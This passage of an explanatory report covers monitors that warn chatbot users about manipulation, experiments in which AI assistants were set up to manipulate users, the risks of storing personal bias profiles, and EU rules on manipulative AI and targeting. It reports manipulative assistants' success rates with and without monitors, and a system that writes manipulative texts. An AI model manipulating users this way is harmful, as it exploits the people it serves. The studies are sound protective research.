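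The content of the warnings probably mattered more. Like the popup, a "Sponsored" label in a chat gives users no information about the merits of what it labels, and it failed too. By contrast, a warning that a website project doesn't need access to someone's whole home folder gives the user a reason to refuse. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, manipulative assistants succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain the risk than when it could only signal one. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

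A warning can also work without referring to a particular message. Orchinik and Rand's general notice about language models reduced persuasion, perhaps because it gave readers reason to doubt the arguments that followed.

The contrast may arise because many of the chat tasks had a better answer, such as a cheaper hotel with better ratings, so a warning could prompt people to check the facts. People who rated political ads had no such facts to check. Higher stakes cannot explain the contrast, since nobody in AI Watchdog stayed at the hotel they chose, and people in DISARM only rated a belief.

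The remaining possibility is a *demand effect*, which occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and behave accordingly. DISARM is the most exposed to this problem. Its users read that the chatbot could be manipulative, took a tutorial on manipulation and then rated the same belief again. Some may have stayed close to their first rating to show that nobody had fooled them.

Two findings suggest that demand effects do not fully explain the results. In AI Watchdog, people who had to answer every warning had at least as strong a hint about the study's purpose as those who could dismiss the warnings, yet they complied more. In *LLM Wardens*, general suspicion should have hurt honest and manipulative assistants about equally, but manipulative ones lost four times as much. A better test would record purchases people made with their own money and give some of them warnings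 at random moments.

### Protection without a profile

All three monitors checked the chatbot's messages or plans for manipulation. None needed a record of the user's personality or biases, so the same warning could serve anyone. This approach also avoids the difficulty of measuring one person's biases.

Profiles did not clearly make the manipulative assistants more successful either. Wachowiak and colleagues gave the assistant a profile in one of each participant's two manipulative conversations. It contained the person's scores on five personality traits and their answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. The profile changed the assistant's success by −18.8 points in the hiring task, −0.2 in the file task, +3.7 in the investment task and +20.1 in the business pitch. The average is close to zero, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. The experiment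 had so few people per task that it could have missed a moderate effect, but there was no significant benefit in the much larger simulations either.

The monitors have to read everything the user and the chatbot write. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They ran the monitor on their own server in their experiment, but they argue that a real one should run on the user's device.

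A model with 70 billion parameters, like theirs, is too large for most laptops, but a smaller one may be enough. In the simulations, manipulative assistants succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. One of the wardens that best balanced protecting users with avoiding false alarms had only 4 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop. No experiment has yet tested a warden this small with real users.

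## How a bias profile can be turned against its owner, and what European law forbids

A tool that warns the traveller about her own habits holds a profile of her biases, unlike a monitor that checks only a chatbot's messages. Such a tool could hurt her in several ways. Its maker could use the profile to sell her things, or someone else could steal or buy it. Learning about a bias could change how she sees herself. An open explanation of how the tool uses her data could also make her trust a recommendation she should have questioned.

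### When the maker sells the profile or loses it

The Intercept (2018) described a confidential document in which Facebook offered to let advertisers target people by how they would behave, what they would buy and what they would think. The predictions came from FBLearner Flow, a system Facebook had unveiled two years earlier. A company that predicts behaviour well may therefore sell access to its predictions, although Facebook, unlike a protective tool, was not a service people joined for protection.

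One maker of protective software has done something similar. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission required the security company Avast to pay $16.5 million for selling browsing data collected through antivirus software and browser extensions that it had advertised as a defence against tracking. Avast did not sell bias profiles, but a buyer could have used a bias model to build them from the browsing data.

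Concern about theft rests mainly on reasoning. A protective tool might measure biases directly, which would make its file more useful to a thief than the guesses advertisers make from people's posts. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments on AI advice, measured susceptibility only weakly predicted who was swayed, so a thief might still gain little. The damage could last, though, because biases are moderately stable over several years and the traveller can't reset a bias as she would a stolen password.

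### Becoming the person in the ad

In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) found that a targeted ad can act as a label for the person who sees it. In one experiment, 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Some students read that the ad was based on their browsing, others read that it was based on details such as their age and gender, and the rest got no explanation.

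According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say the ad suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. The explanation about age and gender had no such effect on their intention to buy. In another experiment, people who saw a behaviourally targeted ad for an environmentally friendly product felt greener and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause afterwards.

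The label had to be plausible. Targeted ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. A bias label would easily seem plausible, since nearly everyone has rushed a purchase. A traveller who reads that she is an impulsive shopper may remember her past impulse purchases and be more impulsive with her next purchase. However, the labels in these experiments were flattering or neutral, and people may react differently to criticism.

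In *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) tested an unflattering label on 120 students who had handed over their Instagram data. Most saw an ad for fitness classes with either a favourable or an unfavourable caption. Petro told some that an algorithm had matched the ad to their data, and others that the system had failed and was showing ads at random. In fact, the ads differed only in their captions, and the students' data played no part.

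The results gave some support to the idea that an unflattering personalised ad can temporarily change how people see themselves. But falsely telling students that the ad was personalised made it seem more personal only when the caption was favourable. With that caption, students told the ad was personalised rated it 4.38 out of 7 for seeming personal, compared with 3.33 for those told it was random. With the unfavourable caption, the ratings were 3.74 and 4.08, a difference that could be due to chance. People may protect themselves from an unwelcome label by doubting that it is about them. This would limit the harm from a false label, but it would also make it harder to convince people of a true one.

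### Random feedback that people take for analysis

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people random statements about their values, presented as an AI model's assessment. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. One patient would live longer after the transplant, and the other had more children to support.

In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, read an assessment saying they cared a lot about life expectancy or about dependents, and then made the same choices again. The assessment had no visible effect. In the second experiment, which had 322 participants, those who received an assessment read it before making any choices. People told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured the patient with the longer life expectancy 56% of the time, compared with 45% for people who received no assessment.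 This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The assessment about dependents had no clear effect.

The third experiment, with 369 people, also varied who had supposedly made the assessment:

| Assessment | Choices of the longer-lived patient |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| "You care more about life expectancy", from an AI | 45% |
| "You care more about life expectancy", from expert psychologists | 60% |
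| "You care more about dependents", from an AI | 42% |
| "You care more about dependents", from expert psychologists | 42% |

Only the psychologists' statement about life expectancy clearly changed people's choices. The 45% for the AI's version matches the figure for people who received no assessment in the previous experiment, so the evidence that a machine's verdict steers people is weak. The evidence is also old, and its participants had never asked a chatbot for personal advice. People who do so every week may give such a verdict more weight. A protective app could also draw on psychologists' authority by mentioning that they designed its test.

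The contrast between the first two experiments suggests that people are harder to steer once they have made some choices of their own. An app could therefore ask the traveller what matters to her in a hotel before telling her anything about herself. But the first experiment also had simpler choices, which may explain why nobody's choices shifted.

People can also believe feedback without acting on it. *Dice in the Black Box* (2018) describes a meter that appeared to rate the emotion in people's writing but moved at random. Twelve users gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Many had tested the meter as they wrote, and many made excuses for it when its reading did not match their mood.

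The *Barnum effect* is people's tendency to accept a vague description of their personality as accurate, whatever its source. "You sometimes decide too quickly under pressure" is one such description. A high accuracy rating from users is therefore poor evidence that a bias profile is right. In a survey for Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), 59% of Facebook users said the site's list of their interests reflected their real ones, and 27% said it did not. Some of the 59% may have talked themselves into agreeing. Petro cites interviews in which people who saw wrong interests on such lists looked for reasons the algorithm might have been right.

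A better test would show some users a stranger's profile and compare their ratings with those of users who saw their own. Until a tool passes that test, its mistakes matter. If it labels people with the accuracy implied by Chiron's trait scores, 37 of every 100 users will get a wrong label. If half of those 37 believe it, about 18 will be misled about themselves.

### Feedback that people can argue with

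A tool can make its mistakes easier to spot by showing the evidence for each claim. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) built communication profiles of 20 employees of one organisation from their meeting transcripts and group chats. A language model searched the records for examples of each trait, rated the person on every item of an established questionnaire and gave a short reason for each rating. The employees rated themselves on the same items, then saw both sets of ratings side by side, with larger disagreements in red and excerpts from their own conversations as evidence.

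Some employees used the excerpts to correct the model, and others changed their ratings of themselves. Those who changed their ratings may have learned something or may have deferred to the model, and nobody can tell which without an independent measure of how they communicate. The model also tended to rate people too highly on socially desirable traits, so a bias profile built in the same way might leave out the weaknesses that a manipulator would look for.

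The wording of feedback may matter as much as the evidence behind it. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a paper on AI systems in workplaces, cites research in which the effect of algorithmic feedback on people's self-image depended on whether they attributed the feedback to their own character or to something outside them, such as a software update. Telling the traveller "This clock restarts when you reload the page" is therefore less likely to change how she sees herself than telling her "You are prone to scarcity bias", because it describes the site rather than her character.

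### An explanation that earns too much trust

In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Kim, Barasz and John studied the effect of explaining to people what data an ad was based on. They first asked 149 people how acceptable they found 30 ways of choosing ads on Facebook. People objected more to ads based on data from other websites than on data from the same site, and more to ads based on guesses about them than on facts they had stated themselves.

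Two experiments then tested whether these objections affected interest in a product. One advertised an online bookshop to 449 people who had just browsed films, and the other advertised an art gallery to 348 people who had filled in a short profile.

| Explanation beside the ad | Interest in the product, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Bookshop: none | 3.87 |
| Bookshop: based on clicks on this site | 3.56 |
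| Bookshop: based on clicks on another site | 2.83 |
| Gallery: none | 2.96 |
| Gallery: based on what you stated | 3.10 |
| Gallery: based on what we inferred | 2.52 |

Only the two unpopular sources clearly lowered people's interest. Everyone, including the people who saw no explanation, had already read that the ad was targeted, so the source of the data caused the drop. This supports Carrella and colleagues' suggestion that a popup might work better if it exposed covert profiling. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to concern about privacy. That explanation is less well supported than the main result because the paper reports the same estimate and standard error for it in three different experiments, which looks like a copying mistake.

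Telling customers what data a recommendation is based on can help the seller if they find that use of their data acceptable. Kim and colleagues tested this on two websites where members of loyalty schemes spend their points. On one, with 9,079 users, the heading above some products changed from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". Clicks on these products rose from about 9% to 10%, and spending on them rose by more than a third. On the other site, with 1,862 users, the heading "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" raised clicks from 8% to 12% but did not clearly change spending.

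Kim and colleagues think such explanations work because members trust these sites. They did not vary trust in the field tests, so something else could explain the effect. In a separate survey of Facebook users, acceptable explanations were associated with greater interest in an ad only among people who trusted Facebook at least moderately.

A protective app depends on its users' trust, so it may be well placed to benefit in the same way. It could recommend a hotel to a user "because you told us you dislike pressure", which would be true but would leave out the commission the app earns and the habits it has inferred from the user's clicks. Nobody has tested this on a protective app, but the loyalty sites show that a small, honest-looking heading can increase clicks even when the products stay the same.

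### Autonomy and the authority of the tool

Supporters of bias feedback can argue that it makes people more autonomous. On this view, a choice is a person's own when it follows from her goals, and a bias she doesn't know about interferes with that. Once she knows that crossed-out prices raise her estimates, she can decide what to do about it.

The evidence partly supports this argument. Personal feedback helped people recognise targeted ads, but showing people a record of their own browsing did not clearly improve their choices. People also learned from watching a stranger play a training game. They seem to gain autonomy mostly by learning how a bias works and what to do about it, which requires little personal data.

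The opposing argument is that people who learn that they are biased may lose confidence in their sound judgements as well as their poor ones. Experiments on feedback offer only indirect support. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), people's confidence in their writing tended to fall after they received criticism, and a positive summary by an AI did not prevent this. Criticism of a text is milder than criticism of someone's general judgement, so bias feedback might do more harm. But less confidence can be an improvement, as when business students who had trained with a debiasing game were less sure of their decision in the motor-racing case and fewer of them made the wrong decision.

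A further worry is that a traveller who takes a bias label seriously seems to have no choice but to rely on the tool's judgement over her own. She can judge most information for herself, but a bias label is a claim that her judgement is unreliable, and she would have to use that same judgement to decide whether the label is right.

This argument is strongest when a label is general. If she is told "You make poor decisions about money", she cannot rely on her own judgement to disagree. A specific bias leaves most of her judgement intact. Even if she is prone to hurry, she can still reload a page and see that the clock restarts. If a tool pairs each claim with a check like this, she can decide for herself instead of having to do what a score tells her.

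Research on personalised advice suggests that influence can grow without a visible gain in trust. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), AI advice that took account of a person's circumstances changed people's decisions. Their ratings of how much the AI had influenced them rose from 4.46 to 5.20, but the experiment detected no change in how much they trusted it or how good they thought its advice was. A company that monitored only its users' trust would miss this increase in influence.

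*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through repeated conversations with an AI model about relationships. Many changes in their attitudes appeared whether or not the model was personalised, so repeated use may matter more than the profile. But personalisation may have affected how open people were to advice and what they told the model about themselves. If personalisation does encourage people to reveal more, each conversation will add to the profile and make the model better able to steer them.

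### Lessons fitted to a person's weaknesses

*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-part system that could eventually tailor inoculation to each person. The Twister writes manipulative versions of a text, the Detector identifies the techniques used, the Defender rewrites the text to remove them, and the Assessor estimates how well this worked. The researchers plan to adapt lessons to individual "cognitive profiles and vulnerability patterns" in future work.

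The experiments so far have measured features such as emotional tone in an existing collection of artificial texts, and did not use the Twister. The Detector recognised appeals to authority and fear well but often failed to recognise red herrings, which distract readers with irrelevant points. The experiments involved no readers, so they do not show that the system makes people harder to manipulate, or that a lesson based on someone's profile works better than a general one.

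A complete version of the system would contain most of what a manipulator needs. The profile would show which technique works on a person, and the Twister would write a message that uses it. An attacker would only have to leave out the Defender and send the message. Volkova and colleagues acknowledge that others could repurpose their methods for attacks and that the analysis raises privacy concerns.

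The likely benefit of a bias profile looks small beside the risk that it will be used against its owner. A profile could help a system choose the lesson a person needs most, but the existing inoculation videos are short enough that the person could watch one on each of five common techniques. Personalized lessons would be more useful if there were hundreds of techniques to learn, or if a general lesson failed to reach the people most at risk.

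### Designs that limit the damage

The maker of a protective tool can reduce these risks by changing where the profile is stored, whether there is a profile at all, who runs the tool, or what the law requires of the company running it.

| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Profile stays on the user's device | Theft from a central database, and sale of the file if the software really keeps it local | The app can still use the profile to steer her, and an update can start sending it out |
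| No stored profile | Theft, sale or later misuse of a profile | A monitor may still read private conversations, and warnings can still mislead |
| Independent provider with no income from sellers | The motive to steer users towards a paying hotel | Theft, honest mistakes and a change of owner |
| Duty of loyalty, which legally requires the provider to put users' interests first | Lawful use of the profile against the user | Theft, misuse that is hard to prove and disputes about what her interests are |

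Keeping the profile on the device is technically realistic, since small models can predict choices in familiar experiments about as well as large ones. But a personal warning can reveal the profile even when the file never leaves the laptop. Imagine that 30% of an extension's users are prone to hurry, and that it hides countdown clocks for 80% of these and, by mistake, for 20% of the others. A website can often detect that something has removed its clock. It can then work out how likely this visitor is to be someone who hurries:

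(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%

The site has raised its certainty from 30% to 63% by watching the defence at work. If the extension hid the clock for every user, the site would learn only that the visitor had installed it. Hiding the clock for everyone is therefore safer and simpler, but when the clock is accurate, even people who never hurry lose useful information.

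The other designs work best in combination. An independent provider can still go out of business and sell its files, but if it deletes the answers after each lesson, it will have little to sell. A duty of loyalty matters most when a tool has to keep some personal data, for example to record that the traveller needs a wheelchair-accessible room. It gives her a claim against the provider if the tool quietly uses her data to favour a partner hotel. The duty would not settle whether a warning is in her interest, since a loyal adviser can be wrong or overprotective.

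### What the AI Act prohibits

European law does not ban models that predict human biases. It restricts some of their uses. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits two forms of harmful influence. Under Article 5(1)(a), a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
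- Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability, but only if the vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The practice must also materially distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm, but it does not have to involve a deceptive technique. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

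An ordinary cognitive bias is not a protected vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because biases such as anchoring affect nearly everybody, whatever their age or income. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support this narrow reading. Under them, extreme poverty can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not qualify, because anyone may experience it. The guidelines also describe the manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a) as typically exploiting cognitive biases or other psychological weaknesses. A seller who exploits a bias could therefore break that rule if its other conditions are met. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

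The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday selling. If a clock leads the traveller to pay €15 too much for a room, her loss is too small for the AI Act to apply. It is less clear whether the Act would apply if a site took €15 from each of a million customers, because Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to groups. Gambling is an easier case, since both rules could apply if a site used a model to find heavily indebted customers and timed its bonuses to keep them playing.

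### Political advertising

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, is stricter about profiles. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political ads must have collected the data from the person it describes and obtained that person's separate, explicit consent to this use. The regulation also bans profiling based on *special categories* of data, which include political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and health.

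These conditions would stop a party from buying the traveller's bias profile from an app and using it to choose her ads. They would not protect every psychological trait. Openness, the trait in the popup experiments, is not a special category of personal data, so a party could ask its supporters to fill in a personality questionnaire, obtain their explicit consent and send them ads that match their answers. An estimate that someone has an anxiety disorder would fall into a special category, because it concerns health. The regulation does not apply to a hotel's advertising.

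### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would update the EU's rules on unfair selling. The existing directive dates from 2005, before targeted feeds and in-app purchases were common. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The new rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, so the existing rules still govern the traveller's booking.

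Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would apply to every trader with an online interface. The Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that come under consumer or data protection law. Unlike the AI Act, Article 10 would not require significant harm or the use of AI. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

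The proposal contains less about profiles. Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling if they use special categories of data, or if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. Article 13 would restrict personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable people, under the same knowledge requirement. Article 12 does not include a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, although according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment did.

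The proposal would define vulnerability by "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair someone's judgement. A lawyer might argue that a strong scarcity bias is a form of credulity, but the wording doesn't settle this. The requirement of reasonable certainty creates another gap, because a seller can profit from a guess. If a tactic earns €2 from each customer who hurries and loses €1 by annoying each one who doesn't, it is profitable if more than a third of the targets hurry. A label that is right 63% of the time is more than accurate enough, yet the seller could truthfully say it was not reasonably certain about anyone.

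Critics have raised broader objections to the proposal, which the Commission expects to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the civil rights network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, also see significant advances, but want closer study of whether the text protects people well enough from personalised prices and when they deal with AI agents.

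### One model, a seller and a protective app

Suppose a hotel site and a protective app use the same model to predict that a traveller will hurry to book when rooms look scarce. The law treats the site and the app differently according to what each does with the prediction.

| Use of the prediction | Under the rules in force | Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| The site shows her a false countdown clock | Illegal, because consumer law bans false claims that an offer is about to end | Still illegal |
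| The site shows a true low-stock message only to people who hurry | Uncertain, though the general ban on unfair practices might apply | Illegal if it manipulates her or materially distorts her choice |
| The site charges her more | Generally legal if the site discloses that it personalised the price automatically | Also illegal if harm is likely and the site is reasonably certain that she is vulnerable |
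| The app tells her that the clock restarts | Legal if the app has a valid basis for using her data | Legal |
| The app steers her to a hotel that secretly pays it | Probably illegal as a misleading practice | Probably illegal under Article 10 as well |
| The app sells her profile to a party for online ads | The party may not use it to target her | No change |

The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, applies to both companies in every row. It requires a legal basis for building the profile and bars the app from reusing the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If the app collected the traveller's clicks to protect her, it would normally need her consent before using them to sell her a room.

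The true low-stock message would be the hardest case to prove. A regulator who opens the page sees an accurate count of the rooms left, with no sign that calmer visitors never see it. To find that out, the regulator would need the site's records, or would need to browse from several test accounts and act hurried on only some of them.
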